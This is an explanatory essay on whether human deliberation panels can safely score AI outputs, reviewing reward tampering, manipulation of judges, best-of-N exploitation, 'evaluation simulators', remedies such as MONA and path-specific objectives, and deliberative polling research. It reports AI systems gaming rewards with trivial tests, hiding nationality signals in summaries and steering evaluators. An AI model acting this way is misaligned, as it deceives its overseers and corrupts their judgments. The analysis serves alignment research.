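Christiano also accepted much of Dai's point, agreeing that people behave badly in some situations and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He disagreed mainly about how urgent and tractable the problem was compared with others. He suggested that if real people were unreliable judges, an AI could answer to idealized people, or to people in a safe environment. Dai replied that even idealized people might not be entirely safe. Christiano's suggestion also raises Carlsmith's question of which idealization to use. Protecting people from threats and exhaustion seems an obvious improvement, but deciding which persuasive arguments to protect them from requires a view about which arguments are good.

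Dai returned to the subject in a 2026 comment on Carlsmith's essay, where he also warned against subjecting human evaluations to superhuman optimization. He argued that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers disagree so much, both within and between traditions. Developers could build one tradition into AI and impose it on everyone else, or try to reproduce the whole range or some compromise, but Dai found none of these options acceptable. He also worried that AI systems might overtake people in most fields while remaining bad at philosophy, and that it would then be too late to stop. In a follow-up, he saw a narrow way out if the systems recognised this weakness and what it implied.

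According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon responds to the problem of disagreement by suggesting that two people who reach different conclusions can look for the point where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. If both decisions still seem equally good, we can accept that both positions are justified. This is sensible for philosophers comparing theories, but it helps less with an AI that has to act on one answer, or a training process that has to give one of two essays the higher reward.

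### Whether there is a better test

Scanlon has called reflective equilibrium "the only defensible method" in ethics. Critics find it almost empty, because whenever they identify a source of error, the method's defenders add the criticism to the list of things to reflect on. Scanlon largely accepts this, but points out that the method still rules out treating any class of judgments as justified before reflection begins, and rules out excluding any class.

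Even if there is no alternative, the test may not be reliable enough to use. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares philosophy with the deformed hands that image generators used to produce. Developers could easily measure progress on hands and collect better photographs because anybody can spot a sixth finger, but they have no equally quick way to recognise bad philosophy. A commenter expected people to notice if AI systems were poor philosophers and to refuse to rely on them, as they would with poor mathematicians. Dai was less confident, partly because AI developers might optimise their systems to persuade people who don't know how to resist bad philosophical arguments.

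In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that reflective equilibrium relies on a mistake. Suppose a stranger who can prove that he is honest asks for $5,000 that you were about to give to a malaria charity. In return, he will roll a trillion-sided die and, if it lands on seven, turn the whole accessible universe into a utopia. Most people feel that they should refuse. Some then conclude that there must be an upper limit to how valuable an outcome can be, since this would justify refusing. DiGiovanni thinks this reasoning is backwards. The value of a utopia should help us decide whether to pay, so we should first ask whether a utopia is less than a trillion times as good as saving a life.

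"We should refuse" just means that we have decisive reasons to refuse. A strong feeling that we should refuse isn't another reason. DiGiovanni would use such feelings only to discover possible reasons, which we must then assess on their own merits. Reflective equilibrium, as philosophers usually understand it, also lets these feelings count directly in favour of a theory.

The best reply is that a strong feeling may be evidence of a good reason that we can't yet put into words. DiGiovanni takes this seriously but considers the evidence weak. People often find the reason behind an intuition quickly, so they have some experience of when to trust such intuitions. They have much less experience with reasons that take years to discover, and he hasn't seen anyone demonstrate a good record of predicting them. This seems a good reason to give unexplained feelings less weight, but not to ignore them.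 A poor record would count against them more than the lack of a record does, and people may need them as protection against clever arguments whose flaws they can't find.

In the pig example, someone might feel on Saturday morning that the first essay is wrong, and discover the missing argument that afternoon. DiGiovanni wouldn't object to using the feeling this way. The disagreement is about someone who still has the feeling on Sunday evening and still can't explain it. That feeling won't affect the AI's reward if the judges score only the reasons they can identify, but it will if they score the conclusion, whether the feeling comes from an unnoticed flaw in the essay or from a prejudice.

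## Why an AI scored by deliberation gains from steering it

Training adjusts an AI system to raise its score, and an essay's score can go up because the essay got better or because its judges changed. Suppose that q(a) is the quality of an answer a, and that c stands for everything else that affects the verdict, such as the briefing, the order of the speakers and what the judges already believe. The score is then

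V(a, c) = q(a) + e(a, c)

where e is the judges' error. Training responds only to V, so it reinforces a gain of 0.1 in e exactly as strongly as a gain of 0.1 in q. Steering means raising e. If the organisers fix c, the system can do this only through the answer itself. If its output also affects c, it has more ways to do it.

### When the system writes the briefing

Suppose a system can give either of two answers, and a group would score them like this on a scale from 0 to 1:

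| | Neutral briefing | Briefing the system wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Answer B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Training favours A if the system writes only the answer, but if the system also writes the briefing, training favours B together with that briefing, because the pair scores 0.8. That is 0.1 higher than A's score, although a group given the neutral briefing would have scored B 0.3 lower than A. If the system happens to produce this pair now and then, training makes the pair more common, even if the system has no plan to deceive anyone.

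These numbers don't show that B is the worse answer. The neutral briefing may have left out an important fact that the system's briefing included, in which case 0.8 is the better-informed verdict. Somebody has to judge the briefings to find out, and that person can be wrong too.

Random checks would help. If the organisers secretly swap in the neutral briefing in a fraction p of cases, B earns 0.8 − 0.4p on average, which is less than A's 0.7 when p is above a quarter. But a stronger system might write a briefing that earned B a perfect 1.0, and the organisers would then have to swap in the neutral briefing in more than half of cases to keep B's average below A's.

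### Four routes to a higher score

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) showed how to use a diagram to work out what a system might gain by controlling. A causal influence diagram has nodes for the system's decisions, facts about the world and the reward, with an arrow wherever one thing influences another. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates the rule for a single decision: an incentive to control something is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the reward. A deliberation can contain at least four such chains.

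One way the AI can steer the verdict is through its answer. An essay can persuade people more than its merits warrant, like the pig essay that opened with a sick child and hid its weak premise. Nobody can remove this path of influence, because good arguments reach the verdict through it too, and a group that the essay couldn't influence would be unable to judge the essay.

The AI could also steer deliberation through the briefing and the order of arguments. If it schedules the weekend, it might learn that its essays score better when the surgeon speaks before the veterinarian. It could exploit this without writing anything false.

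A system can also change the judges over many rounds. An essay that scores badly this month might lead its readers to prefer confident prose, which would raise the scores of later essays. The system gains from this only if its training or selection takes those later scores into account. That could happen if a training episode covered several weekends, or if developers compared whole systems after a year and kept the one with the best average score.

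The last way a system can gain from steering the group arises when it is rewarded for predicting the verdict and the group hears the prediction. Suppose a group left to itself would approve the experiments with a probability of 60%. If the group hears a prediction of approval, that probability rises to 80%. If it hears a prediction of rejection, it rejects them with a probability of 90%. A system that scores a point for each correct prediction does best by predicting rejection, even though the group would probably have approved the experiments without the prediction. What happens to the pigs doesn't affect the system's score, so it scores higher with whichever prediction the group is more likely to follow. Christiano's predictor, whose answers people consult before writing their own, has this structure.

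### Rewards that change along the way

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. In each state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward. A fixed R leaves no room for judges who change their minds. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process as

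⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states and A the set of actions, as before. Θ is a set of cognitive states. Each cognitive state θ includes a person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate things, and R_θ is the reward function of a person in that state. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state. Because the next cognitive state can depend on the action a, the system's actions can change the reward function used to score them.

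In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob objects at first, so the first showing earns −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later showing earns +100. The total becomes positive at the third showing, and the policy with the highest total reward is to keep showing them. The original Bob would want the AI never to do this, and the converted Bob would want it always to. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best according to every set of preferences θ that Bob might come to have. They add that the mathematics can't determine which Bob to trust. The same numbers could also describe a case in which the influence looks like education.

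They compare eight notions of what an aligned AI should maximize, which differ in whose evaluation counts.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converting Bob pays off |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence is fine if it ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in early views and still push people into lives they come to hate |
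| Natural shifts reward | The ones the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help anyone improve on those, and bad influence remains possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of their views unchanged | Often the AI can do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Clickbait pays off, and the AI is less capable |
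| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could reach, all of which must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Often only inaction qualifies |

The story of Derek, who longs to be a poet, illustrates the problem with initial reward. An AI that serves his present ambition and ignores his future preferences will still change those preferences by pushing him into poetry, which he will hate once he is a poet.

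Scoring by considered judgment is a form of final reward, because it uses people's opinions at the end of the weekend instead of those they arrived with. It does so with good reason, since people usually refine their views as they learn. But in Bob's case, final reward favours converting him even if the AI acts only once. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human feedback is similar, and they interpret flattery and concealment by language models as results of that training. Idealized judgment belongs under privileged reward, where they place coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

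Their examples are tiny, and each shows only that a notion can fail, not how often it would fail with a real panel. They also assume that the designers already know every R_θ and how people move between them, so the failures are harder to blame on ignorance. Deliberation seems particularly hard for the cautious notions to handle because it is meant to change what people think. A rule against changing people's views would forbid good deliberation weekends as well as bad ones.

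Shortening the period over which a system maximizes reward has mixed results. Some kinds of influence take many steps, and others lower reward at first and make up for it only slowly, so a short horizon removes the incentive for them. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward will bring the change about once its horizon is long enough, because even a large one-off loss eventually becomes negligible. But clickbait raises reward immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so a longer horizon removes the incentive for it.

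### Picking the best of many answers

A judge can be right nearly always and still be a poor target for an AI to optimize. Suppose a group judges essays perfectly, except for one in a thousand that is worthless but gets the top score. If a system writes 10 essays and submits the one the group would score highest, it submits a worthless one about 1% of the time. With 1,000 essays, this rises to 63%, and with 5,000 to more than 99%. The judges are equally accurate in each case, but the more essays the system writes, the more likely it is to write one they misjudge.

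Developers call this best-of-N selection. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse it with a curve Q(u), the average true quality of answers at rank u, where the judge's least favourite answers have rank 0 and its favourites rank 1. The expected quality of the winner is

V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

When N is 1, every rank counts equally. When N is 64, almost half the weight falls on the top 1% of answers. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of what a thorough search will find. Raising N can make the result worse only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that in some range the answers the judge likes more are worse.

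Whether choosing from more answers keeps helping depends on the judge's errors. It does if the errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores eventually stop indicating quality, and the winner is no better than an answer picked at random. The winner can be even worse than a random answer if the judge's errors are largest on poor answers. This seems plausible for philosophy, where a bad essay may strike readers as either confused or profound.

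Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the trouble starts. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

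n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Suppose right answers average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Then n* is about 7 answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, n* is nearly 3,000. So scoring bad work a little more consistently could improve safety a great deal, and might help more than raising the average score of good work.

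A bad answer with a high reward can also be too rare to notice in ordinary testing. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which the least acceptable of three outputs appears only 2% of the time but has the highest reward, although reward and acceptability generally go together. Selecting answers by reward can look like progress at first. In a worked example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), selection raises true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as the number of candidates grows.

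Random error is enough to make the winner look better than it is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse, where the typical measurement error is as large as the harm. If developers accept such changes only when they appear to help, the accepted changes look on average like improvements about half the size of the harm. More judges would reduce random error, since twelve people rarely misread a page in the same way, but they wouldn't reduce an error that all twelve share, such as being moved by the sick child.

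Experiments give some reassurance. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 answers to each prompt, and rarely found that selecting from more answers made the results worse. All the failures were in code generation. But the tasks had checkable answers, and the researchers warn against assuming that results will keep improving beyond the number of answers tested. Training a model on a judge's scores can search through far more than 32 answers.

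### An impossibility theorem

An AI can learn to predict its judges' conclusions even if they make no mistakes during training. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a system that answers questions about something its evaluator can't observe. The evaluator rewards answers that match their own best guess. An honest system reports what it considers most likely, while a system they call an evaluation simulator reports what the evaluator would consider most likely.

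In one example, an engineer checks whether pieces of code are correct, and every label in the training data is right. A system that predicts correctness and a system that predicts the engineer's labels then earn the same reward. Their predictions differ only later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem generalizes this. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. Suppose also that, whatever the training circumstances, the training method does not favor any system over another that does equally well in training. Then the method may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If those mistakes follow a pattern the system can learn, every sufficiently capable system will be an evaluation simulator.

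Both results assume that the system and the evaluator divide the world into the same variables, and that each question asks for the value of one of them. The main theorem shows that training may go wrong, but not how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out that developers might find a method that favors honest systems, for example by examining what happens inside them, though Friedl and colleagues don't offer one.

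The companion theorem also requires that the system's answer not affect anything the reward depends on, though it can affect the reward itself. An essay that changes its readers' minds breaks this condition, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover deliberation. This is little reassurance, because the theorem describes a system that tells judges what they already tend to believe, and a system that can also change their beliefs has more ways to earn reward.

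In philosophy, whether an evaluation simulator is a problem depends on what makes an answer correct. If a group's considered judgment makes an answer right, the AI should simulate the group. But if answers are right independently of what the group concludes, as realists think, or if the weekend of deliberation is a stand-in for longer reflection, the simulator will repeat mistakes that a better deliberation would have corrected.

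### Fixing the procedure in advance

The simplest remedy is to choose the participants, briefing, speakers and timetable before anyone sees an answer. In the example with two answers, B then earns 0.4 and training favours A. An answer can no longer raise its score by influencing the briefing, but an essay can still persuade beyond its merits, and the judges can still change over the years if the same people keep returning.

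The drawback is that the organisers can't respond to what an essay contains. If it relies on a new kind of heart valve that the surgeon's briefing doesn't mention, the group has to judge without the relevant facts. The organisers could let the group request more information under rules set beforehand. But then an essay might earn a higher score by prompting the group to request a particular expert, so the AI could still partly steer the deliberation.

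### Judges out of reach

Organisers could instead take the score from a deliberation that the system can't influence. They might hold a few hundred weekends before training starts, fit a reward model to the verdicts and never update it. Farquhar and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal of this kind, in which developers learn a model of a person's preferences and freeze it so that the AI gains nothing by changing the person. With a frozen reward model, the system can't raise its score through the briefing, provided it had no part in the earlier weekends. It also gains nothing by changing the judges or announcing a prediction to them, because no later group affects the score.

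A frozen model can't learn, though, so it would keep scoring essays by the opinions of a single year, which is the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe under initial reward. It also keeps its errors while training selects for essays that exploit them. This remedy therefore reduces the risk of changing people but worsens the selection problem, and the AI can still gain through persuasion.

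Closing that route as well would require judges who never read the AI's essay. They could deliberate about pigs on their own, and the AI could earn its reward by reaching the same verdict. But then the AI could never teach the judges anything, and training would reward agreement with their conclusion instead of good reasoning.

### Counterfactual verdicts

A counterfactual verdict is the one a group would have reached if the system had done something else. Farquhar and colleagues describe proposals to base rewards on what would have happened if the AI had not acted. This works well against self-fulfilling predictions. The organisers withhold the prediction from the group on randomly chosen occasions and score the system only on those. In the earlier example, the best prediction is then approval, which has probability 0.6 when the group doesn't hear the prediction. The drawback is that nobody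 can use the prediction on the occasions that are scored.

The same idea applies to the briefing, since a group given a neutral briefing shows what would have happened without the system's version. Applying it to changes over many rounds requires people who have had no contact with the system for years, or a model of what such people would think. It works badly for the essay itself, because a brilliant new argument gets no credit if the score depends on what people would have concluded without reading the essay.

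A related method, called decoupled approval, rewards a different action from the one the system took. Judges might see one briefing while scoring another that the system could have written, so a manipulative briefing would no longer raise its own score. But the judges must still be able to assess the other briefing fairly, and the one they saw may have impaired that ability.

### Leaving some paths out of the reward

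Path-specific objectives generalize these methods. Developers first identify a part of the world that is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a good reward for, which Farquhar and colleagues call the delicate state. They then train the system on the effect its actions would have if the delicate state developed as it would under some default behaviour.

In one example, an AI wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the AI can push them into the river. Ordinary training teaches it to push. If the person's position is the delicate state, the calculation treats the person as still standing there whatever the AI does, so pushing gains nothing and the AI takes the long path. The AI still responds to the delicate state, so it takes the short path if the person falls in by accident.

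In a deliberation, the delicate state might be the judges' values. The method would remove the AI's incentive to steer the deliberation through changes over many rounds. It would do the same for briefings and predictions if developers treat those influences as delicate too. Persuasion is harder to handle because developers would have to keep an essay's influence through understanding while removing its influence through manipulation, and no one knows how to draw the two as separate arrows in the diagram. Even with a correct diagram, experiments alone generally can't measure these effects beyond a single step, so developers would need a simulation of the group or further assumptions about how people respond.

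Removing the incentive to influence people doesn't remove the influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of a service that recommends articles, where users become more interested in whatever they see. The method reduced the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but preferences still drifted, as they did somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if people are what the paper calls "stable", meaning that unintended influence does little harm. This would be difficult to prove for a group reading thousands of AI essays.

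### Short horizons and approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose another approach, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The system can still learn long plans if the overseer can see in advance why each step helps. The researchers prove that a system trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer judging the present step.

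One of their experiments resembles an AI that writes its own briefing. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, and then a program that had to pass them. It earned a reward if the tests were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program could pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

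Approval must not depend on results. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on them from the summary. Ordinary training taught it to signal the nationality through the summary's tone, while MONA did not. When the researchers based approval of each summary on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from it, the hidden signals returned. With a panel, likewise, an overseer should approve a briefing because it looks fair, not because groups who read it gave high scores. Asking expert forecasters how the group will vote would also be unsafe, because a forecaster who notices a manipulative passage will correctly predict a high score.

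With approval of that kind, MONA closes the route through changes over many rounds, and also the briefing route when the briefing and the essay are separate steps. It would close the prediction route only if the overseer approved predictions beforehand instead of checking them against the verdict, which would give up the best test of a prediction. Developers could also undo the protection by comparing finished systems over a year and keeping the highest scorer. An AI can write an essay that persuades beyond its merits in a single step, and the researchers say MONA doesn't prevent an AI from telling people what they want to hear.

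MONA also gives up strategies that overseers can't recognise as good. The paper's example is a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. In philosophy, this would mean giving up arguments whose value people see only after following them to the end.

The approval may also be hard to automate. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a small grid game from the original study, in which a program can cheat by blocking a camera. In the original data, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, and MONA with perfect approval led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned model of it, the best version never cheated but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. These runs were at least 300 times shorter than the original ones, so the program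 may not have learned enough to do the task or to cheat. A reward model trained on a few hundred weekends would also be a learned model of approval, and nobody has shown that MONA works well with one.

Each of these remedies either leaves the AI able to exploit its judges with a persuasive essay or prevents the judges from learning from the essay. This is one reason for interest in debate, where a second AI tries to show the judges what is wrong with the first AI's argument.

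## Field experiments with deliberating citizens

Protecting deliberation from steering is worthwhile only if deliberation improves people's judgment when nobody steers it. Much of the evidence comes from political scientists who bring ordinary citizens together to discuss public policy. Policy questions rarely have known correct answers either, but researchers can measure how far opinions move, how long the changes last and what seems to cause them.

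### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

1. The organisers recruit a random sample that resembles the population.
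2. Participants fill in a questionnaire before they see any material.
3. They receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with different views has checked it for accuracy and balance.
4. They discuss the proposals in small groups, to which the organisers assign them at random. A moderator makes sure that each group covers both sides, and gives no opinion.
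5. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with each other.
6. Participants answer the same questionnaire again, in private.
7. A control group answers both questionnaires but gets no briefing and holds no discussions.

The control group is necessary because people's answers change even without deliberation, either in response to the news or because being asked twice makes them think again. Participants never vote or try to agree on a verdict, so nobody has to tell the group their final view, which should reduce the pressure to conform.

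The discussion seems to be essential. In earlier polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from around the United States completed America in One Room, a long weekend of deliberation in Dallas. Another 844 served as the control group. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They stayed in the same groups of about 13 throughout.

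Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other. These were some of the largest changes:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
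| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The average positions of the two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the change was significant compared with the control group, whose opinions hardly moved. People who had started at 0 or 10 also moved inward on every proposal. Some of that would happen in any repeated survey, since answers at the ends of the scale can only change in one direction, but these participants moved significantly more than the control group. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party, by 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale.

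Opinions shifted to the left on immigration and to the right on the economy, where Democrats worried about the national debt and about a single minimum wage for places with very different living costs. It is therefore hard to explain the results as the work of organisers who favoured one party. But two parties can move closer together while both move further from the best policy, so their agreement doesn't show that their opinions became more accurate.

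Fishkin and colleagues report that participants gained knowledge during the weekend. By the end, though, they were no better at saying which party controlled the House and the Senate, a matter of general political knowledge that was not on the agenda. Ten months later they had improved, presumably because they had started paying more attention to politics.

### What lasted

When the organisers questioned both groups again in July 2020, the participants' policy views had largely returned to what they had been before the weekend. The organisers had combined views on the 26 divisive proposals into a single left–right score, and they could no longer detect an effect of the weekend on this score after allowing for changes in the control group.

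In October 2020, a year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points in the control group's voting intentions and by 28.2 points in the participants'. The gap is equivalent to about twelve in every hundred people switching from Trump to Biden. To check whether the two groups had already differed before the event, the organisers built a model that predicted votes from people's characteristics and opinions in 2019. Its predictions were about right for most participants, but it underestimated support for Biden among those whose views had been slightly left of centre.

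The organisers think the weekend made these people more engaged citizens, who followed the campaign and believed their opinions were worth hearing. This may explain part of the gap, but most of it remains unexplained. In the organisers' analysis, the change in policy views over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by only about two percentage points, and signs of greater engagement mainly predicted whether people would vote at all.

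The results of a later poll held up better. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up study covers an online event where more than 500 people discussed election reforms. The researchers surveyed them and a control group again three months later.

| Position | Before | End of event | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| For restoring the vote to people with felony convictions on release | 50% | 65% | 58% |
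| Against letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49% | 72% | 59% |
| For ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| For auditing a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% |

About half of the change on the first three questions remained. But the study lists only policy changes that were still significant after three months, so opinion change looks more durable than it was across the whole event.

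Developers would collect participants' scores on Sunday evening, so they could use them even if the participants later changed their minds. But one reason to trust considered judgments is that people endorse the results of their own reflection, and by the following summer the average participant in Dallas no longer endorsed theirs. Participants may have forgotten good reasons after returning to their usual news and friends, or the unusual company that weekend may have swayed them only temporarily. The surveys are consistent with both explanations.

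### What moves people

If people changed their minds because they learned relevant facts, we might expect those who learned most to change most. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, tested this with transcripts of an online deliberative poll from 2004. The 264 participants talked in 15 groups for five hours each about Iraq, trade and the economy. Westwood and a team of coders recorded who addressed whom and whether the speaker gave a reason.

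Westwood found that people moved further left the more often a more liberal group member addressed them directly with reasons. Each such remark was associated with a shift of 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Remarks from more conservative members were associated with smaller shifts to the right, on three of the four issues tested. Gains in knowledge, measured with 31 questions about politics and the candidates' positions, barely predicted changes in opinion. He concludes that persuasion between individuals drives most opinion change.

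The study doesn't establish this, because nobody assigned the remarks at random. Someone whose first answer was unusually conservative would have more people to their left to argue with, and would probably give a more moderate answer the second time even if nobody had persuaded them. Westwood's model adjusts for how far people started from the middle of their group, but not for whether they started on the liberal or conservative side. The finding is also limited as evidence about good arguments, because he counted any remark that came with a reason, however poor. He had too few very good and very bad ones to compare.

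In *Change for the Better?*, Neblo asked whether opinions change in the ways theorists of deliberation hope. In 1995, he had 270 American students discuss affirmative action, gay people in the military and a flat tax. They met in unmoderated groups of five, and each group had to reach a decision. The students gave their own opinions about five weeks before the discussion and about five weeks after.

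On affirmative action, 78% of the groups chose an option other than the median of their members' earlier opinions. Before deliberating, the most common individual answer was that affirmative action is always illegitimate, but 35 of the 54 groups decided that race and gender may sometimes count. Opponents of affirmative action usually began by attacking quotas, and had little left to say when others pointed out that most of the options didn't involve quotas. Students' general ideology predicted their answers much less well after deliberation. Their feelings about black people and the women's movement also predicted their answers much less well, mainly because students with colder feelings had moved towards the others. Neblo found no sign of group polarization, the tendency of like-minded groups to become more extreme.

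Who made an argument affected how people weighed it. On affirmative action and military service, students tended to end up agreeing with the members of their group whose opinions they respected. Friendship and trust had no such effect. Respected members had more influence in better discussions, which suggests that students were listening to these members' arguments as well as copying their conclusions. Some of the agreement may have arisen because everyone in a group had heard the same discussion.

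Deliberation about the flat tax went badly. Most groups knew too little about it, and more than a third confused a flat tax with a simpler tax. Students with dominant personalities had much more influence on these decisions than on the other two, and members of racial minorities had less. Neblo had no true control group, but outside events seem unlikely to have produced this pattern.

Westwood's and Neblo's results are more compatible than they look, because a group may need information to have a good discussion even if the members who learn most aren't the ones who change their minds. One person who knows that the option under discussion involves no quotas can change the whole group's decision, and a test of general political knowledge wouldn't detect that effect.

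Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked for signs of real reconsideration in two much larger online polls, which Stanford researchers had run with the technology company Meta. In 2022, 6,342 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and safety in virtual worlds, and in 2023, 1,529 people in four countries discussed generative AI. Both polls had control groups. If everyone becomes slightly more favourable to a proposal, the average changes but the same people remain its strongest supporters. Goyal and colleagues therefore measured whether people changed places, which they call opinion mixing. They compared every pair of participants before and after:

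τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs in reversed order)

A τ of 1 means that nobody changed places, and a τ of 0 means that the first ranking doesn't help predict the second. Deliberation lowered τ on 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second, but the effect was small. In 2022, the typical τ was 0.296 in the control group and 0.248 among people who deliberated, so about 65% of pairs of people kept their order without deliberation and 62% with it. Most of the reshuffling therefore also happened in the control group, whose members only answered the same questions twice. The additional reshuffling could come from careful reconsideration, as Goyal and colleagues suggest, but confusion would also lower τ.

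They also used a language model to code 6,232 statements from a third poll, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. When a group spoke more favourably about a proposal, its members moved further towards it, including those who never spoke on the subject. The connection was stronger when speakers justified their positions, while new ideas made no detectable difference. This poll had no control group, and people whom the briefing had already convinced might both speak for a proposal and rate it higher.

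The measure of justification is a particular problem for anyone who wants to defend a reward with such results. A statement scored well if it included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". The pig essay that opened with a sick child would score very well, and it would lose nothing on Westwood's measure, which counts any reason at all. Both studies make it plausible that people respond to reasons, but neither shows that they respond more to good reasons than to bad ones.

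### Longer deliberation and more diverse groups

A week of deliberation might help more than a weekend. The best comparison comes from Citizens' Initiative Reviews, in which 20 to 24 citizens spend several days studying a measure that the public will soon vote on. They hear from advocates and experts, then write about a page of key facts and arguments for other voters. Knobloch and Gastil (2022), in *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes*, surveyed 318 participants in fifteen reviews between 2010 and 2018.

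Participants in five-day reviews reported an average opinion change of 1.42 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.12 in reviews that lasted about four days. They were also more confident that they had learned enough to decide. But all four of the longer reviews were official ones held in Oregon between 2010 and 2012, with the results printed in the state's voter guide. Most of the shorter ones were unofficial trials elsewhere. The topics differed too, so the extra day may not explain these differences. In most reviews, participants reported their original opinion only at the end, when they may have misremembered it.

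Ideological diversity had no clear effect on opinion change or on how people rated the discussion. This is weak evidence that diversity doesn't matter, because the organisers recruited every panel to reflect the local balance of parties, and fifteen panels are too few to detect a moderate effect.

People who thought the discussion was fair and rigorous were more satisfied and felt better informed, but overall they were not significantly more likely to have changed their minds. Developers therefore shouldn't use participants' satisfaction to decide which deliberations to trust, because an AI could raise satisfaction by making the weekend pleasant without improving anyone's judgment.

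### Whether a second group would agree

A reward should depend more on the essay than on who judged it. None of these studies reran a whole poll with a new sample to see whether the verdict stayed the same. In 2014, reviews in Oregon and Colorado both considered requirements to label genetically modified food, but Knobloch and Gastil measured how much participants changed and did not measure whether the two panels agreed.

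Neblo's experiment offers a more direct test, since 54 groups answered the same three questions. On affirmative action, they split 9, 10, 35 and 0 among the four options, so two groups picked at random would have made the same choice only 47% of the time. The figure is 44% for military service, which had three options, and 42% for the flat tax, which had four. Each group had five students, no moderator and no briefing, and two groups would agree more often if they only had to choose the better of two essays. Still, this is a lot of disagreement for people from similar backgrounds.

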